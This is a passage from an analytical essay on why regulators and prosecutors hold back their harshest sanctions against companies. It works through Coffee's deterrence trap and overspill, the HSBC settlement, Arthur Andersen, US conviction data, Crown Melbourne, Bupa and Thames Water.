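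Since then, British regulators have had less to spend. Kirby and Godwin (2024) report in *Protecting All We Care About* that the budgets of major regulators fell by 41 percent on average between 2009 and 2019, and staff numbers by more than a third. The Environment Agency took 88 percent fewer enforcement actions in 2023 than in 2010. Penalties were often small. The Drinking Water Inspectorate had prosecuted 17 cases since 2010, with an average fine of £63,000. The product safety regulator's three court cases between 2018 and 2021 produced £35,894 in total.

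Campaign groups that want tougher enforcement published these figures, which don't separate the possible causes. Fewer enforcement actions could mean fewer breaches, though it would be surprising if pollution had fallen by anything like 88 percent. Small fines might reflect a low legal maximum, cautious courts or minor offences. The same publication shows that some British regulators do reach the top of the pyramid, at least in a trade with many suppliers. The Gangmasters and Labour Abuse Authority, which licenses businesses that supply workers to industries such as farming, has revoked 349 licences, although revocations have fallen steeply since 2021.

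### The deterrence trap

Even if a legislature removed every cap on fines and funded as many inspectors as it wanted, a firm still couldn't pay more than it has. The American law professor John Coffee (1981) called this the deterrence trap in *No Soul to Damn*.

To deter a firm that weighs its expected losses, a fine must be larger than

gain ÷ chance of being caught and punished.

Coffee gives the example of a company worth $10 million that could gain $1 million from a crime, with an 8 percent chance of being caught. To deter the crime, the fine would have to be $12.5 million ($1 million ÷ 0.08), which is more than the company has. Raising the fine from $10 million to $100 million makes no difference to the company, since either amount would take everything it has. A fine can deter this company only if the chance of being caught is above 10 percent.

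The company might borrow the money or pay in instalments. Coffee thought few lenders would finance the fine of a newly convicted company that might soon face lawsuits as well, and he noted that delaying payment reduces the fine's real value unless the court charges interest.

The trap matters more often when firms can easily hide what they do, and Coffee expected that many could. People who overpay because of a price-fixing agreement may never find out, and people who use a toxic product may not know what harmed them. He thought price-fixing was easier to uncover than most corporate crime, because it involves several firms and many employees, any of whom may talk. A falsified safety test, by contrast, can stay inside one department. Firms can also be slow to discover their own breaches. An ASIC report described in Crikey found that Australia's major financial groups took an average of 1,726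 days, nearly five years, to identify incidents that they later classed as significant breaches.

The trap also applies to closing the company. A company worth $10 million loses at most $10 million when it loses its licence. With an 8 percent chance of being caught, its expected loss is $800,000, still less than the $1 million gain. Revocation would stop further harm, but the threat of it wouldn't prevent the first offence. The benign big gun is therefore limited even when the regulator is willing to use it, because a small firm may fully believe that the regulator would close it and still find the crime worthwhile.

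The trap applies only to breaches that a firm hopes to conceal. Once an inspector has found the breach and told the firm to stop, the 8 percent chance of being caught no longer matters. A firm worth $10 million would give up a $1 million gain if it were certain to lose its licence for refusing. The pyramid can therefore still secure cooperation after discovery, which is what Ayres and Braithwaite mainly designed it to do. Before discovery, compliance depends more on inspection, conscience and penalties for individuals, who can go to prison.

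Individuals also matter because, as Coffee argued, the manager who commits the offence often has different incentives from the company. For example, breaking a rule might carry a 40 percent risk that a court will convict the company, while obeying it carries a 50 percent risk that head office will dismiss the manager for missing a profit target. The company would rather obey, but the manager may break the rule to keep his job, and a heavier fine on the company affects him only indirectly.

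### Who pays the fine

Well before a fine reaches the limit of a firm's wealth, it begins to hurt people who did nothing wrong. Coffee called this overspill and traced it through four groups. Shareholders lose first, as their shares fall in value. Bondholders and other creditors come next, because the firm is now more likely to default. If the fine threatens the firm's solvency, the firm cuts costs and lays off workers. Finally, a firm that faces little competition may raise prices to recover the fine, which passes the penalty on to the customers the law was meant to protect.

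The arguments about these harms are not equally convincing. Coffee allowed that it can be fair for shareholders to bear some of the fine, since they may have profited from the crime. An economic objection to the claim about workers is that a fine for past conduct is a sunk cost, so a firm that was already maximising its profits would gain nothing by closing a profitable plant afterwards. Coffee replied that real firms tolerate waste in good years and cut it in a crisis, and that a firm short of cash may be unable to borrow. The same objection applies to the claim about customers, because a firm that could earn more by charging a higher price had reason to do so before the fine. Coffee had less to say in defence of this claim.

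Coffee believed that judges kept fines low because they understood overspill. In the 1950s price-fixing conspiracy among American makers of electrical equipment, the average fine per company was $16,550. General Electric paid the most, $437,500, which was well under 1 percent of its profit for the year. Prosecutors held back too. Between 1967 and 1970, when the maximum antitrust fine for a company was $50,000 per count, the US Justice Department asked for the maximum in fewer than a third of the cases it won.

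The fines were clearly low, but Coffee's explanation for them is partly inference. A $50,000 fine would not have led to many job losses, so concern for workers can hardly explain why prosecutors declined to ask for it. They may not have thought price-fixing very serious. Overspill better explains restraint when the stakes are high. Coffee imagined a judge announcing a $25 million fine, the company warning that it would have to close plants, and the court then receiving many letters, newspaper editorials and calls from members of Congress. In a real case he cited, a company closed a plant in 1979 and laid off 1,500 workers, which led the Federal Trade Commission to accept an outcome it had earlier obtained an injunction to prevent.

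Very high maximum penalties may also be undesirable, even where judges would impose them. A company facing a $30 million claim with a 10 percent chance of success may sensibly settle for $2.5 million, whether or not it did anything wrong. Coffee thought this danger was smaller when a public agency brings the case. Concerns like these led him to look for other penalties, including a fine paid in the company's own shares.

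### Which limit binds first

The largest fine a firm faces in practice is the smallest of three amounts: what it can pay, what the statute allows, and what a court will impose after considering the bystanders. Which of these is smallest depends on the firm. The table applies the taskforce's proposed formula to two imaginary Australian companies. The smaller has Coffee's numbers and a turnover of A$20 million, and the larger has a turnover of A$20 billion.

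| | Smaller company | Larger company |
|---|---|---|
| Worth | A$10 million | A$50,000 million |
| Gain from the breach | A$1 million | A$50 million |
| Chance of being caught | 8% | 8% |
| Fine needed to deter | A$12.5 million | A$625 million |
| Maximum fine under the formula | A$10.5 million | A$210 million |
| Limit reached first | Its wealth | The statute |

The smaller company would run out of money before its penalty reached the legal maximum, so raising the maximum would have no effect on it. The larger company could easily pay A$625 million, which is 1.25 percent of its worth. But the law caps the penalty at A$210 million, so the company expects to pay 8 percent of that, or A$16.8 million, for a breach that earns it A$50 million. The old maximum of A$1 million per breach would have been a tighter limit than wealth for both companies.

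Tying the fine to the firm's gain doesn't solve the problem either. A fine of three times the gain deters only when the chance of being caught and punished is greater than one in three. If that chance is 8 percent, the fine would have to be more than twelve and a half times the gain.

For a very large and profitable firm, the pyramid's top is missing mostly because of legislation. A parliament could lift the cap on fines, and overspill would be a weak objection to a penalty that cost shareholders 1 or 2 percent and caused no job losses. Coffee doubted, when he wrote, that many companies could pay $100 million, but the comparison on Mondaq implies that Australia's largest bank was earning about A$9 billion a year. Overspill becomes the tighter limit when a sanction would shut such a firm down, because workers and customers would then bear much of the loss.

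Hayne, however, doubted that the law was the obstacle. He observed in his final report that ASIC's written enforcement policies were "entirely consistent" with the pyramid and had not prevented ASIC from taking much stronger steps. He concluded that ASIC's culture was at fault, and that rewriting the policies would matter only if ASIC then acted differently. He also wanted to separate its enforcement staff from colleagues who dealt with the same firms every day, because those colleagues might explain away conduct that would alarm an outsider.

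The taskforce's findings suggest a partial defence of ASIC. When penalties are very low, a case can cost more to bring than it is worth, so weak powers may make officials reluctant to sue. A regulator with A$30 million for all its large cases has reason to hesitate before suing for a penalty of A$1 million. But low penalties do not easily explain the undertakings that ASIC negotiated. Some required a bank to make a "community benefit payment", and according to Hayne's interim report, as described in The Conversation's *Banking royal commission's damning report*, the payment was far less than the penalty that ASIC could already have asked a court to impose.

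## Companies thought too important to convict

US prosecutors have stronger weapons against large companies than ASIC had. As the legal scholars Lund and Sarin explain in *Corporate Crime and Punishment*, a federal court can convict a company of crimes that its employees commit in the course of their work. Prosecutors who can prove the employee's crime can therefore usually convict the company too, but they often choose not to. Instead they may sign a deferred prosecution agreement, in which they file charges but drop them later if the company pays and reforms, or a non-prosecution agreement, in which they file no charges.

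Critics say that prosecutors make these agreements because they fear a conviction would damage the economy. If they are right, prosecutors cannot in practice use conviction against the most important firms, even where the law provides for it and the evidence would support it. The best-documented example is the American government's settlement with HSBC, a London-based bank that then had about 7,200 offices in 85 countries.

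### The HSBC settlement

The main source on the case is the House Financial Services Committee's *Too Big to Jail* (2016). The committee's Republican staff wrote it during a Democratic presidency, and the committee never officially adopted it. The staff had a political interest in embarrassing the Justice Department, but they printed many of the internal Treasury emails they relied on. The Justice Department let them inspect some of its records but handed over none, so the emails show how Treasury officials saw the Justice Department's decision.

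HSBC admitted the facts of its case. From 2006 to 2010, its American subsidiary, HSBC Bank USA, employed too few people to check for money laundering. It rated Mexico in its lowest risk category until at least 2009 and failed to monitor $670 billion in wire transfers from HSBC's Mexican affiliate and $9.4 billion in purchases of dollar banknotes. Drug traffickers, including Mexico's Sinaloa cartel, laundered at least $881 million through the American bank.

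Between the mid-1990s and 2006, HSBC also let through about $660 million in payments that broke American sanctions against Iran, Cuba, Sudan, Libya and Burma. Staff removed the names of customers and countries from payment messages, and some messages carried notes such as "do not mention our name in NY". In 2003, the group's head of compliance acknowledged that altering the messages could lead to action against HSBC, but the practice continued for another three years.

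By early September 2012, the Justice Department's money-laundering section had recommended internally that HSBC plead guilty to criminal charges over its money-laundering controls. On a September 4 conference call, the section's chief told other agencies and officials from Britain's regulator, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), that the department was considering this. A Treasury official later called the announcement a "bombshell".

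Six days later George Osborne, Britain's finance minister, wrote to the chairman of the Federal Reserve, copying the US Treasury secretary. He suggested that American agencies were demanding more from British banks than from comparable American ones, and warned that prosecuting a bank as important as HSBC could spread panic through the financial system, with grave effects in Europe and Asia. On the next call, the prosecutors said their leaders were still "very strongly considering" a prosecution but first wanted to understand its consequences. The FSA's officials did not argue outright against one, but they said that HSBC was the second most systemically important bank in the world and that even a threat to its American charter could cause a global financial disaster.

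The prosecutors then stayed away from the weekly calls for some time. On November 7, HSBC's senior managers came to Washington to argue against a guilty plea. Attorney General Eric Holder joined the meeting, and the department offered a deferred prosecution agreement on a "take-it-or-leave-it" basis, to be ready within a week. But HSBC kept negotiating for almost a month and won changes. Under the first draft, a failing compliance score cancelled an executive's entire bonus for the year, while under the final version it only "could" do so, and only for senior executives.

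The authorities announced the settlement on December 11, 2012. HSBC paid about $1.92 billion, and the government prosecuted none of its executives or employees. Officials had been discussing a total of nearly $2 billion when a guilty plea was still possible, so the agreement spared HSBC a conviction but barely reduced what it paid. HSBC's share price rose that day, according to The Economist, as quoted by the House Financial Services Committee staff.

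### How a guilty plea could have cost HSBC its charter

HSBC Bank USA had a federal charter, and its main regulator was the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. On the September 11 call, the agency's staff explained that a guilty plea or conviction would oblige the Comptroller to decide whether to hold a hearing on revoking the charter. They could not rule out a hearing. British officials also worried about anything that threatened HSBC's ability to settle payments in US dollars. Depositors and other banks might have withdrawn their money as soon as they heard of a hearing, which is presumably why the FSA thought the threat alone was so dangerous.

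But a guilty plea would not have revoked the charter by itself. The Comptroller could have declined to hold a hearing, or held one and left the charter in place. His staff also expected him to consult the Deputy Attorney General, so the Justice Department would have had some influence over the consequence it feared. The FSA had asked only that the agencies plan any guilty plea carefully and prepare for trouble. One way to do that would have been to settle the charter question before HSBC pleaded guilty.

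In the enforcement pyramid, conviction and the loss of a licence are separate levels. Here the law tied them together, so prosecutors could not seek a conviction without risking the loss of the licence. Attaching harsher consequences to a conviction can therefore lower the highest usable sanction.

Ayres and Braithwaite said their example of a pyramid would not fit banking, so the HSBC case does not refute those particular levels. The case is harder to reconcile with the theory of the benign big gun, whose purest example was a central bank with power over bank licences. HSBC altered payment messages for years in a country where the regulator could have closed its subsidiary, although it may simply have expected to avoid detection.

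A state regulator had been bolder with Standard Chartered, another British bank. On August 6, 2012, the New York Department of Financial Services ordered it to answer charges over at least $250 billion in transactions with Iran. Reuters reported that the bank might lose its New York licence. Standard Chartered settled eight days later for $340 million, and federal officials hurried to finish the HSBC case before New York could act first again. A threat to revoke a large bank's licence can evidently be credible if the agency making it seems willing to accept the risk of carrying it out.

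### What Holder said about large banks

On March 6, 2013, Holder told the Senate Judiciary Committee that some financial institutions had become so large that "it does become difficult for us to prosecute them". He said this happened when prosecutors heard that charges would damage the national or even the world economy. He added that this inhibited the department from reaching outcomes he would have thought more appropriate. Kreps and Wilson's work on reputation may explain why officials rarely admit in public that they cannot use a sanction.

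After much criticism, Holder told a House committee on May 15 that people had misconstrued him. He said that "banks are not too big to jail" and that the department would bring any case against a bank if it could prove the case beyond reasonable doubt. A week later, the acting head of his Criminal Division testified that harm to third parties was never the decisive factor.

The House Financial Services Committee staff conclude that Holder misled Congress, and that the department's leaders overruled the recommendation because they feared for the financial system. Their evidence makes this likely but doesn't prove it. HSBC had admitted the facts, so weak evidence against the bank can hardly explain the decision, and the consequences of a conviction dominated the discussions in September. But the staff quote no message in which Holder or his deputies give their reasons, and HSBC's promises to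 reform may also have influenced the decision.

The evidence that a conviction would have caused a crisis was thin. The Justice Department asked the Treasury what effect a conviction might have, and a Treasury under secretary testified that the Treasury could offer no "meaningful assessment". The most alarming forecasts came from British officials, who had reason to protect a British bank. Federal Reserve governor Daniel Tarullo complained privately that the FSA was taking a light-touch approach to enforcement at the industry's request.

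Prosecutors might still have been right to hold back. If a guilty plea carried a 1 percent chance of a crisis costing $500 billion, the expected cost would be $5 billion, more than twice what HSBC paid. But nobody can easily tell a 1 percent chance from a 0.01 percent chance, and the bank and its home government gain by making the danger sound large.

### Arthur Andersen as a warning

The fear of convicting companies stems in large part from the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron. Brickey recounts in *From Enron to WorldCom and Beyond* that Enron announced a $618 million quarterly loss on October 16, 2001. That Friday, it told Andersen that the Securities and Exchange Commission had opened an inquiry. Four days later, Andersen's Enron team began destroying documents wholesale.

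Prosecutors indicted Arthur Andersen in March 2002, and a jury convicted it of obstructing justice. According to *The Last Gasp at Andersen*, the firm stopped auditing public companies less than six months after the indictment, and 85,000 employees around the world had to find other work. Most of them had never worked on Enron's account. The Supreme Court later overturned the conviction on narrow technical grounds, but Diermeier and Crawford note that Andersen no longer existed by then.

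Lawyers concluded that even an indictment could be a "corporate death penalty". *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* (Markoff 2012) argues that this view came to dominate the literature and that the Justice Department implicitly accepted it. The timing of settlements roughly fits this account. Federal prosecutors signed between two and five deferred or non-prosecution agreements a year from 2001 to 2004, then 16 in 2005 and 37 in 2007. But prosecutors also liked the agreements because they could write reforms into them, so the timing alone does not show that fear of destroying companies caused the increase.

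Andersen's collapse is also a poor guide to what would happen to other companies. An auditor's business depends on people trusting its audits, and shredding a client's documents damages that trust whether or not prosecutors charge the firm. It is therefore hard to say how much of the collapse the indictment caused and how much the scandal would have caused anyway.

Prosecutors indicted Andersen despite warnings that an indictment would be fatal. *Andersen's Fall From Grace*, another article by Brickey, attributes their decision partly to Andersen's long record of trouble with regulators and its refusal to admit guilt as a firm. The threat of prosecution was one of the few remaining incentives for it to change. On this account, the government moved up the enforcement pyramid much as Ayres and Braithwaite recommended.

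### What became of 51 convicted companies

Markoff pointed out that nobody had studied what usually happens to companies after a conviction. Using the law professor Brandon Garrett's database of convicted organisations, he identified the 51 publicly traded companies convicted between 2001 and 2010 and traced what became of each.

Corporate Crime Reporter's *The Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* gives the results. Thirty-six of the companies were still in business, on the same stock exchange and under the same name, and had not merged. Another 11 had merged or found a buyer on favourable terms. Only four had failed, and Markoff judged that the conviction had caused none of these failures. (Andersen was a partnership, so it was not in the sample.)

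This is good evidence that a conviction does not usually destroy a public company, but much weaker evidence about the companies that prosecutors chose not to convict. Suppose 10 of 100 guilty companies would collapse if convicted. If prosecutors identify those 10 and give them deferred prosecution agreements, a study of the 90 convicted companies will find no collapses, even though the fear of collapse was justified for the other 10. Prosecutors were already worried about another Andersen in most of the years Markoff studied, so they probably did some of this sorting.

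The sample is also small. Even if prosecutors had picked the 51 companies at random, finding no failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6 percent. A prosecutor could reasonably accept that risk for a restaurant chain but not for a bank that other banks depend on.

Markoff accepted that some companies might be at risk and proposed that prosecutors identify them by asking whether a conviction would threaten the company's core business. A convicted oil company can usually go on selling oil, but an auditor barred from signing public companies' accounts loses most of its business. *Crime and Punishment*, a study of corporate prosecutions, similarly names financial institutions and pharmaceutical companies as businesses that a conviction can cripple. Markoff would reserve deferred prosecution agreements for companies whose core business is threatened and seek convictions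 against the rest.

HSBC is a hard case for this test. Its American subsidiary needed a charter to operate, which suggests that a conviction did threaten its core business. But a government agency could choose not to revoke the charter, whereas no official could make Andersen's clients keep trusting it. A better test would depend on what the licensing agency would do after a conviction, which prosecutors can find out by asking the agency.

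Markoff also disputed the other main argument for deferred prosecution agreements, that they let prosecutors demand reforms. He found that many of the companies' plea agreements had also imposed compliance programmes. *Crime and Punishment* describes such terms as unusual, and the U.S. Sentencing Commission reports that courts ordered a compliance programme for only 18 of the 110 organisations sentenced in fiscal year 2025. Both claims can be true if prosecutors are able to get reforms through a guilty plea but seldom try.

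### The fall in convictions and the size of the firm

Federal courts convict far fewer companies than they used to. Claypool (2025) counted the cases in *Federal Data Shows Steep DOJ Enforcement Drop in Fiscal Year 2024* for Public Citizen, a consumer group that campaigns for tougher enforcement. His prosecution counts come from Sentencing Commission data on organisations that courts have sentenced, and his counts of deferred and non-prosecution agreements come from a separate database. The last column of the table is calculated from his figures. Fiscal years begin in October, so they match presidential terms only roughly.

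| Presidential term | Successful prosecutions | Agreements | Agreements as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton, first | 455 | 7 | 2% |
| Clinton, second | 1,001 | 6 | 1% |
| Bush, first | 820 | 14 | 2% |
| Bush, second | 800 | 102 | 11% |
| Obama, first | 673 | 133 | 17% |
| Obama, second | 647 | 182 | 22% |
| Trump, first | 442 | 137 | 24% |
| Biden | 382 | 74 | 16% |

Corporate convictions peaked at 304 in 2000, before Andersen's collapse, and fell to 80 in 2024. Deferred prosecution agreements made up for only a small part of the decline. Between Clinton's second term and Biden's term, prosecutions fell by 619 while agreements rose by 68.

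Leniency towards large firms cannot explain most of this decline either. Claypool reports that about 70 percent of the companies prosecuted between 1992 and 2021 had fewer than 50 employees, and only about 6 percent had 1,000 or more. If that proportion held in Clinton's second term, about 60 of the 1,001 companies were large, so ending convictions of large companies altogether would have produced only about a tenth of the actual drop. The rest of the drop must be mostly in convictions of small and medium-sized firms, which would not have harmed the economy.

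The figures also don't show whether companies were committing fewer crimes, because the American government does not measure corporate crime. Lund and Sarin used three indirect measures instead: reports by financial institutions of suspected crimes involving insiders, consumer complaints about financial products, and tips from whistleblowers to the Securities and Exchange Commission. All three rose during the 2010s. They acknowledge that people may simply have become more willing to report misconduct, especially since whistleblowers could win large rewards.

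Corporate prosecution also varies between administrations. Garrett's *Declining Corporate Prosecutions* compared the last twenty months of Obama's presidency with the first twenty of Trump's. Cases against financial institutions fell from 71 to 17, cases against public companies from 34 to 13, and total corporate penalties from $14.15 billion to $3.4 billion. The starting point may have been unusually high, because Garrett's first period overlaps with a surge of agreements in fiscal year 2015 that Public Citizen (2024) attributes largely to a special programme for Swiss banks. Still, the economic importance of banks the size of HSBC did not change with the president, so a swing like this must have other causes.

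The argument that prosecutors favour large firms rests on how they resolve the cases they do bring. In 2023, according to Public Citizen, 10 of the 14 companies that received agreements had at least 5,000 employees. Courts sentenced 113 organisations that year. If 6 to 8 percent had 1,000 or more employees, as in other years, seven to nine large companies were convicted. On this rough estimate, more than half of the large companies whose cases ended that year received an agreement, compared with at most 4 percent of the smaller ones.

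Fear for the economy is only one possible reason for this big difference. Large companies can afford better lawyers, and they are more likely to have the compliance departments and internal investigations that prosecutors reward. Of the 36 convicted organisations for which the Sentencing Commission has details in 2025, only one had an effective compliance programme. Claypool's list of 2024 agreements also includes one with a Las Vegas casino company and one with eBay, whose employees had harassed a couple who criticised it online. Prosecutors are unlikely to have spared either company to protect the economy.

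Lund and Sarin found a related pattern in penalties when they compared public companies prosecuted more than once between 2001 and 2018 with those prosecuted only once. The repeat offenders were much larger, and their fines were about twice as big on average but tiny relative to their assets or number of employees. Some of this is expected, because a company with 100,000 employees has more people who might break the law than a company with 1,000. But it suggests that fines that hurt a smaller firm can barely affect a large one.

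More recent figures give less support to the idea that some firms are too big to convict. The U.S. Sentencing Commission recorded about 6 convicted organisations with 1,000 or more employees in fiscal year 2024 and about 21 in 2025, when the total for organisations of all sizes rose to 110. *Corporate Resolutions 2025 Year-End Update* (2026), by Gibson Dunn, a law firm that negotiates settlements for companies, counts only 14 deferred and non-prosecution agreements in 2025. It also reports that all eight settlements since 2022 with criminal penalties and forfeitures of $1 billion or more included a guilty plea. Between 2009 and 2020, by contrast, prosecutors resolved six cases with criminal penalties that large through deferred or non-prosecution agreements.

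Prosecutors therefore seem more willing to insist on a guilty plea in the largest cases than they were at the time of the HSBC case. How much this matters depends partly on which company pleads guilty. In two of the six earlier cases, a subsidiary pleaded guilty while its parent signed an agreement. The 2025 figures also largely reflect decisions prosecutors made before the second Trump administration took office.

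That administration has promised not to prosecute companies that report their own crimes, cooperate and reform, unless there are aggravating circumstances. The law firm Gibson Dunn counted 74 corporate criminal resolutions in 2025, down from 104 in 2024. Another firm, Paul, Weiss, counted only 34 for 2025, 21 of them guilty pleas, so the totals depend heavily on which cases a firm includes. Common Dreams reports that Public Citizen's tracker lists more than 170 companies against which the administration has cancelled or frozen enforcement, a count that includes civil cases.

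### The executives

Prosecutors who spare a company seldom charge the people responsible either. This suggests that fear for the economy is not the main reason for leniency, because prosecuting a banker does not endanger the bank's charter. Garrett found that prosecutors charged individuals alongside only 134 (27 percent) of the 497 deferred and non-prosecution agreements that organisations signed between 2001 and 2018. His earlier research, which Lund and Sarin cite, showed that most of the people charged up to 2014 were low-level employees and that fewer than a third of them went to prison.

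In the 2015 Yates memo, the Justice Department told its prosecutors to concentrate on individuals. Garrett found no noticeable increase in cases against individuals over the next four years. Lund and Sarin suggest that senior executives are hard to charge because they are far removed from their subordinates' crimes. That explanation has more to do with how large companies divide up work than with how badly the economy needs them. It also fits HSBC poorly, because the Manhattan district attorney's office said when the settlement was announced that senior managers had known of the sanctions violations, approved them and encouraged them.

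## Licensed companies that are hard to replace

Prosecutors in the HSBC case had to consider that the bank's American subsidiary might lose its charter after a conviction. Many other companies need a licence to operate, and the agency that granted it can often withdraw it without a criminal trial. Whether officials will do so depends partly on the company's size, but often more on how quickly and cheaply others could take over what it does.

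A regulator could close a nursing-home company with 3,000 residents in a city where rival homes have 4,000 empty beds, and find every resident a place nearby. If it closed a company with 30 residents in a remote town, 200 kilometres from the nearest empty bed, those residents would have to move far from their families and friends.

Revoking a licence can interrupt several things at once:

- an essential service, such as water, that customers cannot go without for even a few days;
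- jobs, both at the company and at the businesses that depend on it;
- public revenue, such as the special taxes that a casino pays;
- people's homes, if the company houses its customers.

How long the interruption lasts depends on what has to be replaced. If only the owners or managers are unfit, someone else may run the same buildings with the same staff. A casino or a water network can keep operating under a new company, but an auditor like Arthur Andersen has little to hand over except its people and its reputation.

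### Crown's casino in Melbourne

Crown Melbourne has an exclusive licence to run the casino in Melbourne, Australia. In 2021 a royal commission under Ray Finkelstein, a former judge, found it unsuitable to hold that licence. Finkelstein called its conduct "illegal, dishonest, unethical and exploitative". The company had avoided tax, allowed money laundering, dealt with criminals and exploited gamblers.

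The regulator could cancel, suspend or vary an unsuitable operator's licence, impose a fine of up to A$1 million, or issue a letter of censure. The Royal Commission into the Casino Operator and Licence dismissed the fine and the letter as inadequate in *The path to suitability*, its report's chapter on remedies. That left the regulator few options between a trivial penalty and the loss of the casino. In an earlier inquiry, in 1983, Xavier Connor had recommended a power to cancel casino licences, but he feared it would not be "as effective a sanction as it seems on the surface", because witnesses had warned him that cancellation would harm tourism, jobs and the state's economy.

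Crown made this argument. During the hearings, its directors' lawyers wrote to the responsible minister without sending the commission a copy. They said that losing the licence would put Crown in default on its loans and threaten more than 11,000 jobs, and that it was "not in the public interest for Crown to fail". Finkelstein thought the letter brazen and its claims overstated. The letter gave no sign that Crown had discussed the problem with its lenders. The casino was very profitable, so someone would always buy it at some price, and a new operator would need most of the staff.

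Finkelstein still recommended against cancelling Crown's licence immediately. The casino would probably have shut for a time, which would have hurt the hotels, restaurants and shops around it in an economy already weakened by the pandemic. But he gave more weight to his belief that Crown was willing and able to reform. The case is therefore only partly about a company too important to close, since he might have accepted the economic harm if he had thought Crown was beyond reform.

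The law also allowed the regulator to suspend the licence and put in an outside manager. Finkelstein expected this to take months to arrange, because Crown owned the surrounding complex and many staff worked in both the casino and the rest of the complex. It might also have stalled the reforms. He proposed instead that Crown keep its licence for two years under a special manager who could give its directors binding instructions. Crown would then lose the licence unless the regulator was "clearly satisfied" that it had become suitable.

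Finkelstein conceded that people who wanted the licence cancelled had a reasonable case. He drew on an English Court of Appeal decision about three gaming clubs whose owners had sold them after the authorities cancelled their licences. The court held that a change of ownership could make a company fit to hold a licence again. But it also warned that cancellation would lose much of its force if owners could run a club disgracefully, make a great deal of money and then sell it to somebody respectable. Crown's owners eventually sold the company to the investment firm Blackstone. They lost control of it but were paid for their shares, which left them better off than if they had kept a casino that had no licence.

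The Victorian government accepted all 33 of the commission's recommendations, SBS reported. It set up a new regulator, the Victorian Gambling and Casino Control Commission (VGCCC), and Parliament raised the maximum fine from A$1 million to A$100 million. According to the VGCCC's *Crown Melbourne Ltd* (2024), the regulator took five disciplinary actions against Crown over its past misconduct and fined it A$250 million in total. Under the old maximum, one fine for each action would have totalled at most A$5 million.

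Early in 2022, the VGCCC also found that nobody had ever required Crown to plan for losing its licence, although other major gambling licensees had to. If the VGCCC had removed Crown, it would have had no workable way to keep the casino open, and Crown could have made the handover harder. So it prepared a "Plan B". It worked with the government to strengthen the powers of a statutory manager, kept a commercial adviser ready to take the job, and got Crown and Blackstone to agree to keep providing the services the casino would need. Parliament had also provided that Crown would lose its licence automatically unless the VGCCC declared itself satisfied by 14 April 2024, so officials could not spare the company by putting off the decision.

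In March 2024, the VGCCC found Crown suitable, without ever having used Plan B. Its claim that the casino would have kept running without interruption is therefore untested, and it comes from the agency that drew up the plan. It is also impossible to separate the effect of the threat from the effects of the fines, the new owners and two years of close supervision. Crown was still Melbourne's only casino operator, and the statute had always allowed cancellation, but arranging a replacement made cancellation more usable and therefore a more plausible threat.

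### Bupa's nursing homes

Bupa, a British healthcare company, ran more nursing homes in Australia than anyone else in 2019. *Bupa's nursing home scandal is more evidence of a deep crisis* (Sheehy, 2019) reports that inspectors found 45 of its 72 homes in breach of health and safety standards. They judged residents to be at "serious risk" in 22 homes. The authorities sanctioned 13 homes by withholding government funding and banning new admissions, so at least nine of the 22 received no such sanction.

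Sheehy, an Australian scholar of corporate law, thinks responsive regulation is flawed because regulators stop halfway up the pyramid when a company is too big to fail, or believes it is. They then keep issuing warnings for months or years while the company collects profits that may exceed any eventual penalty.

This is a plausible reading of Bupa's case, but Sheehy offers it tentatively and cites no statement from the regulator about why it went no further. The regulator may have feared rehousing thousands of residents, but it may equally have believed that Bupa was improving, or have been slow. The sanctions it used were also fairly high on the pyramid. A ban on admissions reduces a home's income as beds fall empty, without making any current resident move.

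Bupa's size should in one respect have made it easier to discipline. A regulator can close just one of its 72 homes to show the company that the threat of closure is real. The safety of doing so depends on how many beds are empty near that home, not on how many homes the company owns elsewhere. A chain becomes hard to replace as a whole only if the regulator has to act against all its homes at once, or if the company threatens to leave the country.

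### Thames Water

Thames Water supplies about 16 million customers in London and other parts of southern England, and households cannot switch to a rival. In May 2025 Ofwat, which regulates the finances and service of water companies in England and Wales, fined it £104.5 million over its wastewater business and £18.2 million over dividends. The total of £122.7 million was the largest penalty Ofwat had ever imposed, according to the BBC's *Thames Water fined £122.7m in biggest ever penalty*.

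Thames has paid only part of it. On behalf of the government, Katz (2025) set out the payment plan in *Letter from Lord Katz to Baroness Blower*. The company paid 20 percent, or £24.5 million, by the end of September 2025. It must pay the remaining £98 million or so by 31 March 2030, or soon after it either completes a financial restructuring that leaves it with more cash or emerges from special administration, if that is earlier.

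Ofwat agreed to wait because Thames was short of money. EconoTimes' *Thames Water Debt Reaches £19.81 Billion as Ofwat Reviews Rescue Plan* (2026) reports that Thames's pre-tax profit for the six months to September 2026 was £156 million, down from £414 million a year earlier. The Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee's *Reject Thames Water investors* (2026), a summary of a report by MPs, reports that further penalties could exceed £900 million over five years. That is about £180 million a year, more than the company's pre-tax profit for those six months. The MPs describe a "doom loop", in which fines for poor service leave less money to improve it. Coffee's overspill usually reaches customers through higher prices, but here it can also reach them through leaking pipes and sewage in rivers.

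Parliament did provide a more severe sanction, special administration, in which the High Court appoints an administrator to keep the water running while the company is restructured and sold. Only the environment secretary, or Ofwat with her consent, can apply for it, and they must show insolvency or a serious breach of duty (Mortimer, 2026, *Zack Polanski Attacks Labour’s Water Industry Links*). The owners can lose the company without any customer losing their supply, which in principle solves the problem that makes revoking a water licence unthinkable. By early December 2026, nobody had used special administration against Thames.

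Ministers say the company has not met the legal threshold, and the findings of the committee of MPs partly support them. The committee found the rules so vague that an application based on bad performance alone would risk a legal battle, which left insolvency as the only credible route. If that is right, the sanction is unavailable against exactly the kind of firm that worries proponents of responsive regulation, one that can pay its debts but keeps breaking the rules.

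Campaigners dispute the legal argument. Good Law Project's *Thames Water* (2026) points out that Thames had been in fundamental breach of its licence for more than two years and could carry on only because Ofwat had accepted its recovery plan in 2024. Ofwat could declare that the plan had failed, which the group believes would make the company insolvent at once. The group also rejects the claim that an administrator would have to put creditors' returns first, because the Water Industry Act 1991 makes delivering services the overriding duty. No court has ruled on these points in Thames's case. If the group is right, what officials treated as a legal barrier was largely within their control.

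Cost is another likely reason. Armstrong (2026), in *Burnham risks £2bn bill in Thames Water special administration*, put the possible bill for taxpayers at £2 billion, or £125 for each of the 16 million customers. The MPs argued that a later sale might recover some of the money. Earlier in the year, a minister had said in a debate that the government wanted a "market-led solution" and would apply for special administration if Thames became insolvent (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

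The government's position on Thames Water shifted several times during 2026. In June the environment secretary, Emma Reynolds, said she was "not convinced" by a £10 billion rescue bid from London & Valley Water, a consortium of the company's senior creditors, AFP reported in *UK govt opposes private rescue bid for Thames Water* (Terra Daily). In July Armstrong reported that Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, was set to push the company into special administration. By mid-November, according to Mortimer, the government had shelved that plan.

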